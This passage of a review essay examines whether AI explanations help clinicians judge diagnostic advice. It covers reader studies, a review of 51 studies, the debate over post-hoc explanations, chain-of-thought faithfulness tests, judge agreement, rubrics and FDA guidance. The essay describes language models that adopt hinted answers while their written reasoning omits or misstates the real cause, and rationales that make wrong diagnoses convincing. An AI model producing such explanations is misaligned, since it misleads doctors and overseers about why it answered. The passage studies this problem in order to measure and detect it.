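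Part of the gain also came from better advice. Asking GPT-4 to reason step by step made it right in 16 of the 20 cases instead of 15. If almost nobody would have solved the extra case with wrong advice and about 90% solved it with right advice, that case would account for about 4.5 points of the step-by-step group's 7.2-point lead in accuracy over the single-diagnosis group.

Spitzer and colleagues checked for this in two ways. A regression that accounted for whether each diagnosis and explanation was correct still favoured step-by-step reasoning. They also separately analysed the cases where all three outputs were equally right or equally wrong. Accuracy in those cases was 77.6% without AI, 89.6% with a single diagnosis, 95.8% with a differential and 94.0% with step-by-step reasoning, and the reasoning had no significant effect. The percentages and group sizes imply that this check used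 only eight cases, apparently easy ones, so it could easily have missed a real benefit. The experiment is good evidence that asking for step-by-step output improves the final diagnosis, but weaker evidence that reading the steps causes the improvement.

The differential did surprisingly badly, given that doctors learn to consider alternatives. Its first suggestion was wrong in seven cases, and in three of those the right disease was second on the list. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five looks complete and discourages doctors from considering other diseases. That could explain why the radiologists missed diseases that were not on the list, but not why they so often passed over the right one in second place. The ranking may have led them to favor the first suggestion. They rated all three kinds of help about equally useful, so they gave no sign of noticing any of this.

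### When a better rationale makes a mistake more convincing

A study by Taehee Lee and colleagues in *Radiology* (August 2026) seems to contradict this result. According to RT Medical's *Expertise is what separates help from trap*, ten readers diagnosed 100 patients from chest images, first without help and later with one of two models. GPT-5 received clinical data and a radiologist's written description of the images, and was right in 76% of cases. GPT-4o received the images themselves and was right in 27%. Both models gave a rationale with each suggestion, and the readers chose from a list of possible diagnoses.

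According to AuntMinnie's *Model confidence, reader expertise affect reader-LLM collaboration*, higher-quality rationales made readers less likely to reject correct suggestions (odds ratio 0.79) but more likely to accept incorrect ones (odds ratio 1.71). If readers would otherwise reject 20% of correct suggestions and accept 30% of incorrect ones, better rationales would change those rates to about 16% and 42%. In 100 cases with the more accurate model, readers would then accept about three more correct suggestions and three more incorrect ones. With the less accurate model, they would accept about one more correct suggestion and nine more incorrect ones.

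The model wrongly suggested synovial sarcoma for a 50-year-old woman with a mass in her chest wall. Its rationale scored 4 out of 5 for quality, and four of five readers accepted the diagnosis. In another case, a man with diabetes had mucormycosis, a fungal infection. Three of five readers had first chosen a different diagnosis, but all five chose the right one after reading a rationale that scored 5.

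Readers with more expertise or more confidence in their own diagnosis were less likely to accept incorrect suggestions (odds ratios 0.54 and 0.80, respectively). This counts against the hope that explanations will help non-specialists most, because non-specialists are the least able to tell a good argument for the wrong disease from one for the right disease.

The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Both found that explanations can make doctors more willing to accept correct advice. When the advice was wrong, Spitzer and colleagues found no benefit of full reasoning over a single diagnosis, which is compatible with Lee and colleagues' findings. Spitzer's experiment also could not test the most dangerous combination, a wrong diagnosis with an error-free explanation, because every wrong diagnosis in the step-by-step group came with an explanation that contained errors.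 Lee's study had no condition in which readers saw a suggestion without a rationale, so it can't show whether doctors would do better without one.

Lee's result is also weaker because the researchers randomised which model a reader got, but not the quality of each rationale. A model can probably write a better argument for a wrong disease when that disease closely resembles the right one, and readers would find such a mistake harder to catch whatever the text said. To separate the effect of the rationale from the effect of the resemblance, researchers would have to give some readers a strong rationale and others a weak one for the same wrong diagnosis.

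### Earlier experiments with boxes, heatmaps and text

Researchers had found similar problems before language models were common in hospitals. In *AI advice on x-rays improves interpretation among nonexperts*, Morton describes an experiment by Gaube and colleagues in which annotations on chest X-rays made internal and emergency medicine physicians significantly more accurate. Radiologists became more confident but not significantly more accurate.

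Jabbour and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, tested whether explanations keep clinicians from being misled by a bad model. They gave 457 US hospital clinicians written cases of acute respiratory failure. The AI advice came either from a standard model or from models the researchers had deliberately biased, for instance to diagnose pneumonia too often in patients aged 80 or over. About half of the clinicians also saw heatmaps explaining the advice. The clinicians' accuracy was 73.0% without AI, and the table shows how it changed with it.

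| | Advice only | Advice with heatmaps |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased models | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

A heatmap is supposed to help most when a model is biased, because it may reveal that the model relies on the wrong thing. Here it recovered only about two of the 11 points lost, a difference that could easily be due to chance. This result suggests that many clinicians would not act on a heatmap even if it exposed a shortcut such as the letter code.

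In 2022, 220 US physicians, 132 of them radiologists, took part in an experiment that compared two kinds of explanation for advice on chest X-rays. Some saw a box around the abnormal region (a local explanation), and others saw a typical X-ray of the suggested disease for comparison (a global explanation). When the advice was right, physicians who saw boxes were correct 92.8% of the time and those who saw typical X-rays 85.3%. When the advice was wrong, the figures were 23.6% and 26.1%, too close to show a difference. The boxes also led physicians to accept advice faster, whether it was right or wrong, but physicians did not rate them significantly more useful than the typical X-rays.

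Radiologists had prepared both kinds of explanation for an AI system that didn't exist, so neither could be faithful to a model. The boxes still changed physicians' decisions, so a gain in accuracy is not evidence that an explanation is faithful.

*Fool Me Once?* (Kayser, Menzat et al., 2024) compared written explanations with heatmaps. The study recruited 85 doctors and medical students who had learned to read chest X-rays but were not specialist radiologists. Each judged 80 X-rays, 20 with the AI's advice alone and 20 each with the advice plus a heatmap, a written explanation or both. The advice was right 70% of the time. Three radiologists also scored how much correct information each explanation contained, which measures groundedness rather than faithfulness.

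Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the four conditions. But when the advice was wrong, participants who read text alone were 6.2 points less accurate than those who saw heatmaps and 7.3 points less accurate than those who saw both. They were most at risk when the written explanation was mostly correct but the diagnosis was not. In one example, the AI wrongly suggested bleeding in the lungs and gave an explanation that the radiologists had scored highly. In another, it wrongly suggested a collapsed area of lung, and the poor explanation helped participants spot the mistake.

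A well-grounded explanation helps a doctor only if wrong diagnoses tend to come with worse explanations. When the quality of the explanations matched the correctness of the advice, text and heatmap together raised accuracy by 6.3 points over advice alone. A developer who improves a model's explanations without improving its diagnoses could remove the flaws in the explanations that help doctors notice wrong diagnoses.

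The participants tended to prefer the less helpful explanations. On average, they ranked text alone first and heatmaps last. They also thought the model with heatmaps was 17% less accurate than the one with text, although both gave equally accurate advice.

### The pattern across 51 studies

*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 51 studies in which people judged or used explanations of medical images. The table shows how many studies measured each outcome directly.

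| Outcome | Studies | Positive result |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical usefulness, as rated by clinicians | 22 | 20 |
| Understanding | 33 | 25 |
| Trust | 33 | 24 |
| Diagnostic decisions | 34 | 23 |
| Safety, such as resisting wrong advice | 6 | 2 |

The studies were mostly small, with a median of ten clinicians, and the reviewers judged about 60% of them to be at high risk of bias. Only six measured safety, and two of those found that explanations made it worse. In one of the two, with 28 clinicians reading breast cancer images, more detailed explanations lowered diagnostic accuracy and had no effect on trust.

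The count for diagnostic decisions is too generous because it includes studies where the benefit came from the AI's prediction, not the explanation. In one, 35 neurosurgeons graded brain tumours on 25 MRI scans. They were right 82.5% of the time alone, 87.7% with the AI's prediction and 88.5% when they also saw a heatmap. Ud Din and colleagues list the rise from 82.5% to 88.5% as a positive result for explanations, but 5.2 of those 6 points came with the prediction alone. The further 0.8-point rise with the heatmap was not statistically significant, and 31% of the decisions that neurosurgeons changed after seeing it changed for the worse.

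Two larger tests of heatmaps also found little benefit. During the COVID-19 pandemic, 45 emergency physicians received predictions and heatmaps for real patients, and did not change their diagnoses. In an experiment with 92 radiologists and 2,760 decisions about mammograms, heatmaps did not reduce reliance on wrong suggestions. People had designed these explanations by hand, so the review discusses the mammogram study but leaves it out of its counts. Physicians in an eye-tracking study looked no more closely at explanations when the advice was unsafe, which may help explain results like these.

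Ud Din and colleagues are more hopeful about explanations that use examples or clinical concepts. Both studies with positive safety results made clinicians compare cases or arguments. One presented evidence for and against a diagnosis, and the other showed similar past cases and raised accuracy from 78.8% to 80.9%. The two studies had only ten and 16 participants. The strongest study in favour of examples had 118 participants, but they were not medical experts, and the reported advantages were in understanding, trust and satisfaction. It probably should not have been included in a review of clinicians' judgements. It is plausible that examples work better than heatmaps, but there is still very little evidence for this. Spitzer's differential diagnosis, which also offered alternatives, is a reason for caution.

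### The dispute over post-hoc explanations

Researchers disagree about what to conclude from such results. Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021), in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, describe how existing methods can fail when a doctor uses them to make decisions about an individual patient. Until better methods exist, they prefer rigorous validation, which means testing a model's performance on data like its training data and on data from elsewhere. They warn against requiring explainability for clinical use.

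Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring (2026), in *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI*, accept that post-hoc explanations only approximate a model's reasoning, but say they can still be useful. They argue that doctors rely on colleagues' explanations even though people often misdescribe how they reached a judgement, and that scientists learn from idealised models that are literally false.

Their main evidence is an experiment by Senoner and colleagues, in which radiologists looked for lung lesions on chest X-rays. Those who saw heatmaps were 4.7 percentage points more accurate than those who saw only the AI's output. They were also more likely to follow the AI when it was right and overrule it when it was wrong, as a useful explanation should help them do. A heatmap might help with this task just by showing radiologists where to look, as a trained lesion detector would. That would still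 be a benefit, which supports the view that an explanation need not be faithful to be useful.

Hatherley and colleagues also argue that explanations improve users' "functional understanding", their ability to predict how the output would change if the input changed. This argument supports unfaithful explanations less than Hatherley and colleagues suggest. In the invented pneumonia case, a doctor who wrongly believed that the opacity drove the output would mispredict the output for other patients. An explanation can leave out most of a model's calculation and still support good predictions, but only if it is right about which inputs matter.

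The comparison with human colleagues has a similar weakness. A doctor's trust in a colleague's explanation depends partly on that colleague's training and track record, which are closer to validation than to explanation. Hatherley and colleagues partly accept this, since they recommend combining post-hoc explanations with information about a system's design, training data and reliability. A doctor could use that information to justify a decision even without the heatmap.

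The evidence supports each side on a different point. Senoner's result, and Kayser's result for text combined with heatmaps, support the claim that explanations can help doctors judge advice. Spitzer's 12.2-point gain supports it less directly, because the advice improved too. The results for the neurosurgeons, the emergency physicians and Jabbour's biased models support Ghassemi and colleagues' warning against treating an explanation as a safeguard. Lee's results suggest that even a good explanation can be a poor safeguard. If a regulator accepted any plausible explanation as proof of safety, a developer could meet the requirement with text that made doctors worse at catching mistakes.

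Validation also has limits. The 1990s pneumonia models would have passed a test on hospital records despite their error about asthma. A doctor also can't tell from good average accuracy whether the advice for the next patient is right. None of these experiments compared an explanation with a plain statement of how often the model is right for similar patients. That comparison would directly test the alternative Ghassemi and colleagues propose.

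Hatherley and colleagues also propose reducing over-reliance by making doctors wait 30 seconds or record their own judgement before they see the advice. But a doctor who has already committed to a diagnosis may resist right advice as well as wrong advice. Spitzer and colleagues cite research in which diagnostic suggestions improved accuracy when doctors received them before forming a hypothesis, but helped very little afterwards. Deciding first also doesn't fully prevent over-reliance. Lee's readers had already diagnosed every patient without help, and better rationales still made them more likely to accept the model's mistakes.

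## How far the measurements can be trusted

Clinicians' decisions can't show whether an explanation is faithful, so researchers rely on tests that score faithfulness. The score depends on both the model and what the researchers count as faithful. In *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, Young (2026) separated these two effects by scoring the same explanations in three ways.

Young gave 12 open models 498 questions on science and general knowledge, with hints towards wrong answers. In 10,276 cases a model switched to the hinted answer. Young then used three methods to judge whether its chain of thought acknowledged the hint:

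- A keyword search for 38 patterns, such as "the professor suggested".
- The same search, followed by a vote among three language models on the cases it missed.
- Claude Sonnet 4, which judged whether the text treated the hint as a reason for the answer.

The keyword search gave a faithfulness rate of 74.4%, the search with the vote gave 82.6%, and Claude gave 69.7%. The 74.4% figure is doubtful because Young's breakdown by type of hint implies about 82%. The gap between methods was much larger for some hints.

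| Hint | Search and vote | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|
| A professor's opinion | 97.3% | 53.9% |
| The model's own earlier answer | 68.6% | 35.5% |
| An answer in the question's metadata | 60.4% | 69.9% |

In a typical disagreement between the search and Claude, the model writes that the professor suggested B and that its own analysis of the chemistry also led to B. The search counts this as an acknowledgement, but Claude doesn't, because the model attributes its answer to the chemistry. Young considers both readings defensible. However, the model had given a different answer before it saw the professor's opinion, so its explanation probably misreports the cause, and Claude's reading comes closer to measuring faithfulness. Claude could also be lenient, as when it accepted a vague phrase about the "expected format" as a reference to the metadata.

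The choice of method also changed which models looked best. Qwen3.5-27B ranked first of 12 by the search and vote but seventh by Claude, while OLMo-3.1-32B rose from ninth to third. Young had no human labels, so the experiment can't show which method is most accurate. But because results depend on the method, Afolabi and colleagues' counts on exam questions, which came from a phrase search, shouldn't be compared with rates from a stricter judge.

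### Can an explanation be faithful without mentioning the hint?

Zaman and Srivastava (2025) object to hint tests altogether in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* Their title is a reply to Barez and colleagues' *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*. They argue that a model's computation is spread over many parts, so any readable account must leave things out, and an explanation that omits the hint may be incomplete without being unfaithful.

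Researchers first ran a hint test on three small models with non-medical questions, and at least 80% of the explanations failed. They then ran two other tests on the explanations that had failed. One replaced the reasoning with three dots and counted it as faithful if the answer changed. More than 20% passed in many settings, and up to 60% in one. The other trained the model to forget one reasoning step at a time and checked whether its answer changed. Of the Llama-3.2-3B explanations that they could test this way, at least half passed. Gemma-3-4B did better on the three-dots test and worse on the forgetting test, so the alternatives to hint tests do not agree with each other either.

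Their most useful experiment separates two routes by which a hint can affect the answer. It combines the question, with or without the hint, with the reasoning the model wrote before or after seeing the hint:

direct effect = P(hinted answer | hint, old reasoning) − P(hinted answer | no hint, old reasoning)

indirect effect = P(hinted answer | no hint, new reasoning) − P(hinted answer | no hint, old reasoning)

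Suppose the model gives the hinted answer a probability of 10% with no hint and the old reasoning. Adding the hint but keeping the old reasoning raises this to 40%, so the direct effect is 30 points. Using the new reasoning without the hint raises it from 10% to 35%, so the indirect effect is 25 points. When the hint was a professor's opinion, the indirect effect was clearly different from zero for all three small models on all three question sets, even though the reasoning never mentioned the professor.

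This is good evidence that the reasoning affected the answer. It is weaker evidence that the reasoning was faithful, because a one-sided argument can also affect an answer. For example, a colleague's opinion might lead a model to write a biased case for pneumonia, which then makes the model more likely to answer "pneumonia". A doctor who reads that case would not learn that the colleague's opinion had influenced the model.

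Zaman and Srivastava also sampled 128 explanations per question and calculated how often a group of k would include at least one that mentions the hint. For Gemma, with the professor's opinion as the hint, this reached nearly 90% with groups of 16, though a doctor usually reads only one explanation. The researchers take the rise as a sign that models often leave the hint out for brevity, and they argue that a steady rise with k counts against chance mentions. But this measure rises with k whenever some explanations mention the hint and others don't. If each explanation had an independent 13% chance of mentioning the hint, about 89% of groups of 16 would include a mention (1 − 0.87¹⁶).

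In the current version of their paper, Barez and colleagues accept that hint tests can overstate unfaithfulness, but reply that any notable amount of unfaithfulness is dangerous. A better reply is that their definition requires an explanation to disclose every critical cause, and a hint that changes the answer is surely critical. They have the stronger case for medical use. But the two papers agree on more than their titles suggest, since Barez and colleagues also write that a high rate of mentioning hints would not prove that the rest of the reasoning is faithful.

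### How good are automated judges?

Researchers increasingly use language models as judges because they are cheap. Claude scored all of Young's cases for $48.99. The usual check is to compare a judge with people, but the percentage of matching verdicts can mislead. Zaman and Srivastava's judge agreed with their own labels 80% of the time. However, only 36% of the mentions it reported were real, and it found only 31% of the real ones. Together, these figures imply roughly the following for every 100 explanations:

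| | Researchers found a mention | Researchers found none |
|---|---|---|
| Judge found a mention | 5 | 9 |
| Judge found none | 11 | 75 |

A judge that always answered "no mention" would have agreed with the researchers 84% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by subtracting the agreement that chance would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

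The judge found mentions of the hint in 14% of cases and the researchers in 16%. They agreed in 80% of cases, but unrelated verdicts at those rates would agree in 74.5% (0.14 × 0.16 + 0.86 × 0.84). Kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, is therefore (0.80 − 0.745) / (1 − 0.745), or about 0.22, which is too low to trust this judge's verdict on a single explanation. Zaman and Srivastava's conclusions still held when they repeated their two alternative tests on explanations that contained none of the hint's words.

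Correcting for chance agreement matters for Young's judges too. On hints about a professor's opinion, they agreed in 56.5% of cases, but kappa was only 0.06. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* describes an audit of 21 judge models in which raw agreement was 33 to 41 points higher than kappa. If a paper reports only that raw agreement was 90%, its judge's kappa may therefore be only about 0.5.

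Disagreement among experts also limits what such a comparison can show. Suppose two doctors each make independent mistakes on 10% of yes-or-no judgements. They will agree with each other 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). A perfect judge would agree with either doctor only 90% of the time, and a judge that agreed more often would have to be making some of the same mistakes as that doctor. A majority vote of three such doctors would be right about 97% of the time, so it makes a better reference. But adding more doctors won't correct a misconception they share.

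Clearer instructions can improve agreement between raters. IDEA, a tool for grading the reasoning in medical trainees' notes, had reliability scores of 0.53 to 0.64, where 1 means perfect agreement. A revised version reached 0.84. Moll and colleagues' confidence score for X-ray explanations may also need clearer instructions, since their radiologists hardly agreed on it.

### Scores that compare an explanation with an expert's

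Some measures compare a model's explanation with one written by an expert. MedThink-Bench has 500 difficult medical questions with step-by-step rationales from experts. A language model checks how many of the expert's points an answer covers, and its scores correlate strongly with clinicians' scores. But strong correlation doesn't mean that the scores agree, because a judge that scored every answer two points higher than the clinicians did would still correlate perfectly with them.

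*LExT* (Shailya, Rajpal and colleagues, 2025) shows that a common way of comparing a model's explanation with an expert's can give nonsense a high score. The method turns each text into a list of numbers and measures how similar the lists are. A model's nonsense about a "testbed" and a chat session scored 0.88 against an expert explanation that recommended opioids for a patient with broken ribs. A blank explanation scored 0.31 against another expert text.

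LExT therefore multiplies the similarity by a weight based on medical terms:

weight = (terms shared with the expert / terms in the model's explanation)^0.2

The nonsense contained no medical terms, so its score fell to zero. But because the exponent is small, the weight is still 0.63 when only one in ten of a model's terms matches the expert's. Matching terms also can't detect a reversed meaning. "Do not give morphine for this pain" could get the full weight even if the expert recommended morphine.

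LExT also measures stability by asking the same question five times and subtracting the variance of the similarity scores from 1. In one example, the similarity was 0.87 on the first attempt and 0.32 on the fifth, when the model wrote gibberish. If the other three attempts had matched the first, the stability score would still be about 0.95, even though one of the five explanations was useless.

The final LExT score combines plausibility and faithfulness. In one example, a plausibility of 0.87 and a faithfulness of 0.47 gave 0.61, their harmonic mean. Swapping the two scores would give the same result. But an explanation that convinces readers without being faithful is much more dangerous than a faithful one that doesn't convince them, so researchers should report the two scores separately.

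### What rubrics for clinical reasoning leave out

A rubric is a list of criteria for scoring a written answer. The October 2026 rubric review divides clinical reasoning into six dimensions and finds no instrument that covers all six.

| Dimension | Main instruments | What they leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Summarising the patient's problem | IDEA, revised IDEA, ART | Designed for people, so they need testing on language models |
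| Choosing diagnoses and treatments | HealthBench, MedR-Bench, ER-Reason | Whether the stated reasoning caused the answer |
| Following events over time | TIMER-Eval | Whether a later record replaces an earlier one |
| Responding when a key fact changes | MamaBench | Other specialties and long records |
| Expressing the right uncertainty | SCT-Bench, a benchmark by Du and colleagues | How uncertainty should change as records accumulate |
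| Faithfulness | Afolabi and colleagues' removal test | Anything beyond multiple-choice questions |

These measurements work in very different ways. MedR-Bench compares a model's reasoning with published reports on 1,453 patients. MamaBench uses 217 pairs of cases about mothers and children, in which changing one detail changes the correct diagnosis. Du and colleagues checked whether models preserve a doctor's level of uncertainty, such as keeping "possible" as "possible", and found that they did so less than half the time.

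Counting every criterion equally can also hide serious failures. In a study by Ismail and colleagues that the review describes, models met 80% to 90% of simple, low-stakes criteria but only 32% to 42% of those essential for safety. A model could get a fairly good overall score while often failing to send patients to emergency care.

The review found no clinical study that traces causes inside the model, for instance by changing its internal values and measuring the effect on the answer. Probably none exists, but the search was not exhaustive. One person screened the sources and did not keep a complete log. The review also found only one clinical study that tests faithfulness by removing evidence or reasoning, and it missed others, such as Matton and colleagues' work on exam questions.

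In September 2026, the same team, Jiang and colleagues, proposed its own rubric for scoring seven areas from 1 to 5: factual accuracy, the reasoning process, diagnosis, events over time, uncertainty, safety and communication. Raters also flag critical safety errors separately, so a high communication score can't offset a dangerous drug dose. Clinicians still have to decide which findings and actions matter in each case. Nobody has yet tested whether raters using the rubric agree, or whether its scores measure what they should.

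A rubric that scores only the text, like this one, can't detect an unfaithful explanation and may favour one. In the invented pneumonia case, a true explanation citing the letter code would score worse than a false one citing the opacity. Developers who trained a model to maximise its rubric score would therefore reward explanations that leave out the shortcut.

### Controls for a removal test

Removing a finding can change a model's output for reasons unrelated to that finding. In an invented example, a model answers 1,000 questions, and researchers then ask it the same questions again, altered in different ways.

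| Change to the question | Answers that change |
|---|---|
| None | 80 |
| Remove one irrelevant detail | 120 |
| Remove one finding that the explanation cites | 200 |
| Remove several irrelevant details | 150 |
| Remove every finding that supports the same diagnosis | 550 |

Only about 80 of the 200 changed answers can be attributed to the cited findings, because 80 answers change when the researchers repeat the question and another 40 change because of the editing itself. Without the other rows, the researchers would report that 20% of the cited findings affected the answer. The subtraction is approximate, since some answers might change for more than one reason. Asking each version many times would give a better estimate.

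The irrelevant detail should be about as long as the cited finding, come from a similar place in the text and leave the same kind of gap when removed. Otherwise, the comparison can't separate the effect of losing medical information from the effect of strange wording. Barez and colleagues similarly warn that editing a model's reasoning may produce text the model would never have written. Its answer might then change because the text is unfamiliar, not because the deleted step mattered.

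Removing related findings together accounts for redundancy among them. In the table, this changes 400 more answers than removing a similar amount of irrelevant text. The model therefore depends heavily on the group, though seldom on any single finding. A faithful explanation could cite the whole group but shouldn't present a single finding as decisive.

Removing several parts of the question at once does not deal with redundancy inside the model. Barez and colleagues give the example of a model that explains √144 = 12 by writing that 12 × 12 = 144. Deleting that step leaves the answer unchanged, perhaps because the model has memorized the answer or can calculate it another way. The step may still have contributed to the original answer.

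The most informative control is a model with a known rule. Researchers could train a classifier to report pneumonia whenever the letter code appears, then confirm on new X-rays that adding or removing the code changes the output but adding or removing an opacity does not. They would then know that an explanation naming the code is faithful and one naming the opacity isn't, and could check whether their faithfulness test distinguishes the two. Zaman and Srivastava similarly conclude that separating different kinds of omission would require settings in which the model's reasoning routes are known. MedGround-Bench partly meets this requirement, since its filter identifies a region that the answer depends on, but not what the model uses within that region.

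A known rule also makes it possible to correct a test's results for its errors:

true share of faithful explanations = (share that pass − false pass rate) / (true pass rate − false pass rate)

Suppose the test passes 90% of the faithful explanations of the planted rule and 20% of the unfaithful ones. If 34% of another model's explanations pass, the estimated share that are faithful is (0.34 − 0.20) / (0.90 − 0.20), or 20%. This assumes that the test makes errors at the same rates on both models. A planted rule is usually simpler than what a real medical model has learned, so researchers should plant several, including one in which either of two findings is enough to produce the prediction.

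### What the FDA asks developers to show

US law excludes decision support software from the definition of a medical device if it meets four conditions. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), issued on January 29 to replace a version from earlier that month, explains how the agency interprets them. The fourth condition is that the software must be intended to let health professionals independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they don't rely primarily on those recommendations. The FDA's advice on how to meet this condition is not binding.

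This is a condition for avoiding device regulation, not a rule for all medical AI. Software that analyses medical images fails a different condition, so a chest X-ray classifier is a device however good its explanations are. Software that makes recommendations to patients is also a device. Software for urgent decisions, such as a sepsis alarm, fails the fourth condition because doctors are unlikely to have time to review the basis for its output.

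For software that could qualify, the FDA recommends that developers:

- state its purpose, its intended users and the patients it is for;
- list the medical information it needs;
- describe in plain language how the algorithm works, what data it relies on and how well it did in validation studies;
- show relevant facts about the patient, including any missing or unexpected data.

One of the FDA's examples is software that lists treatments for kidney failure. The software names the practice guideline it follows, describes how the patient's data match the guideline's criteria, and reports any missing information.

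Here the FDA is mostly asking for grounding and for evidence that the software works. It also comes close to asking for faithfulness. It recommends that professionals be able to understand how the software applied its logic to the patient, and the "basis" of a recommendation ought to mean what the recommendation rests on. A program that matches patients to written criteria can easily meet this, because the match is its calculation. But a language model could recommend a treatment for one reason and display a guideline that happens to support that treatment. The FDA's recommendations for this condition do not include a test that would detect this, such as changing the cited patient data and checking whether the recommended treatment changes. They mention usability testing, but doctors can find an explanation usable even when it doesn't give the real reason for the recommendation.

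The FDA may address this in future rules for generative systems. In August 2026, it published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI and asked for comments on how to assess their risks, evaluate them before sale and monitor them afterwards (FDA, 2026).
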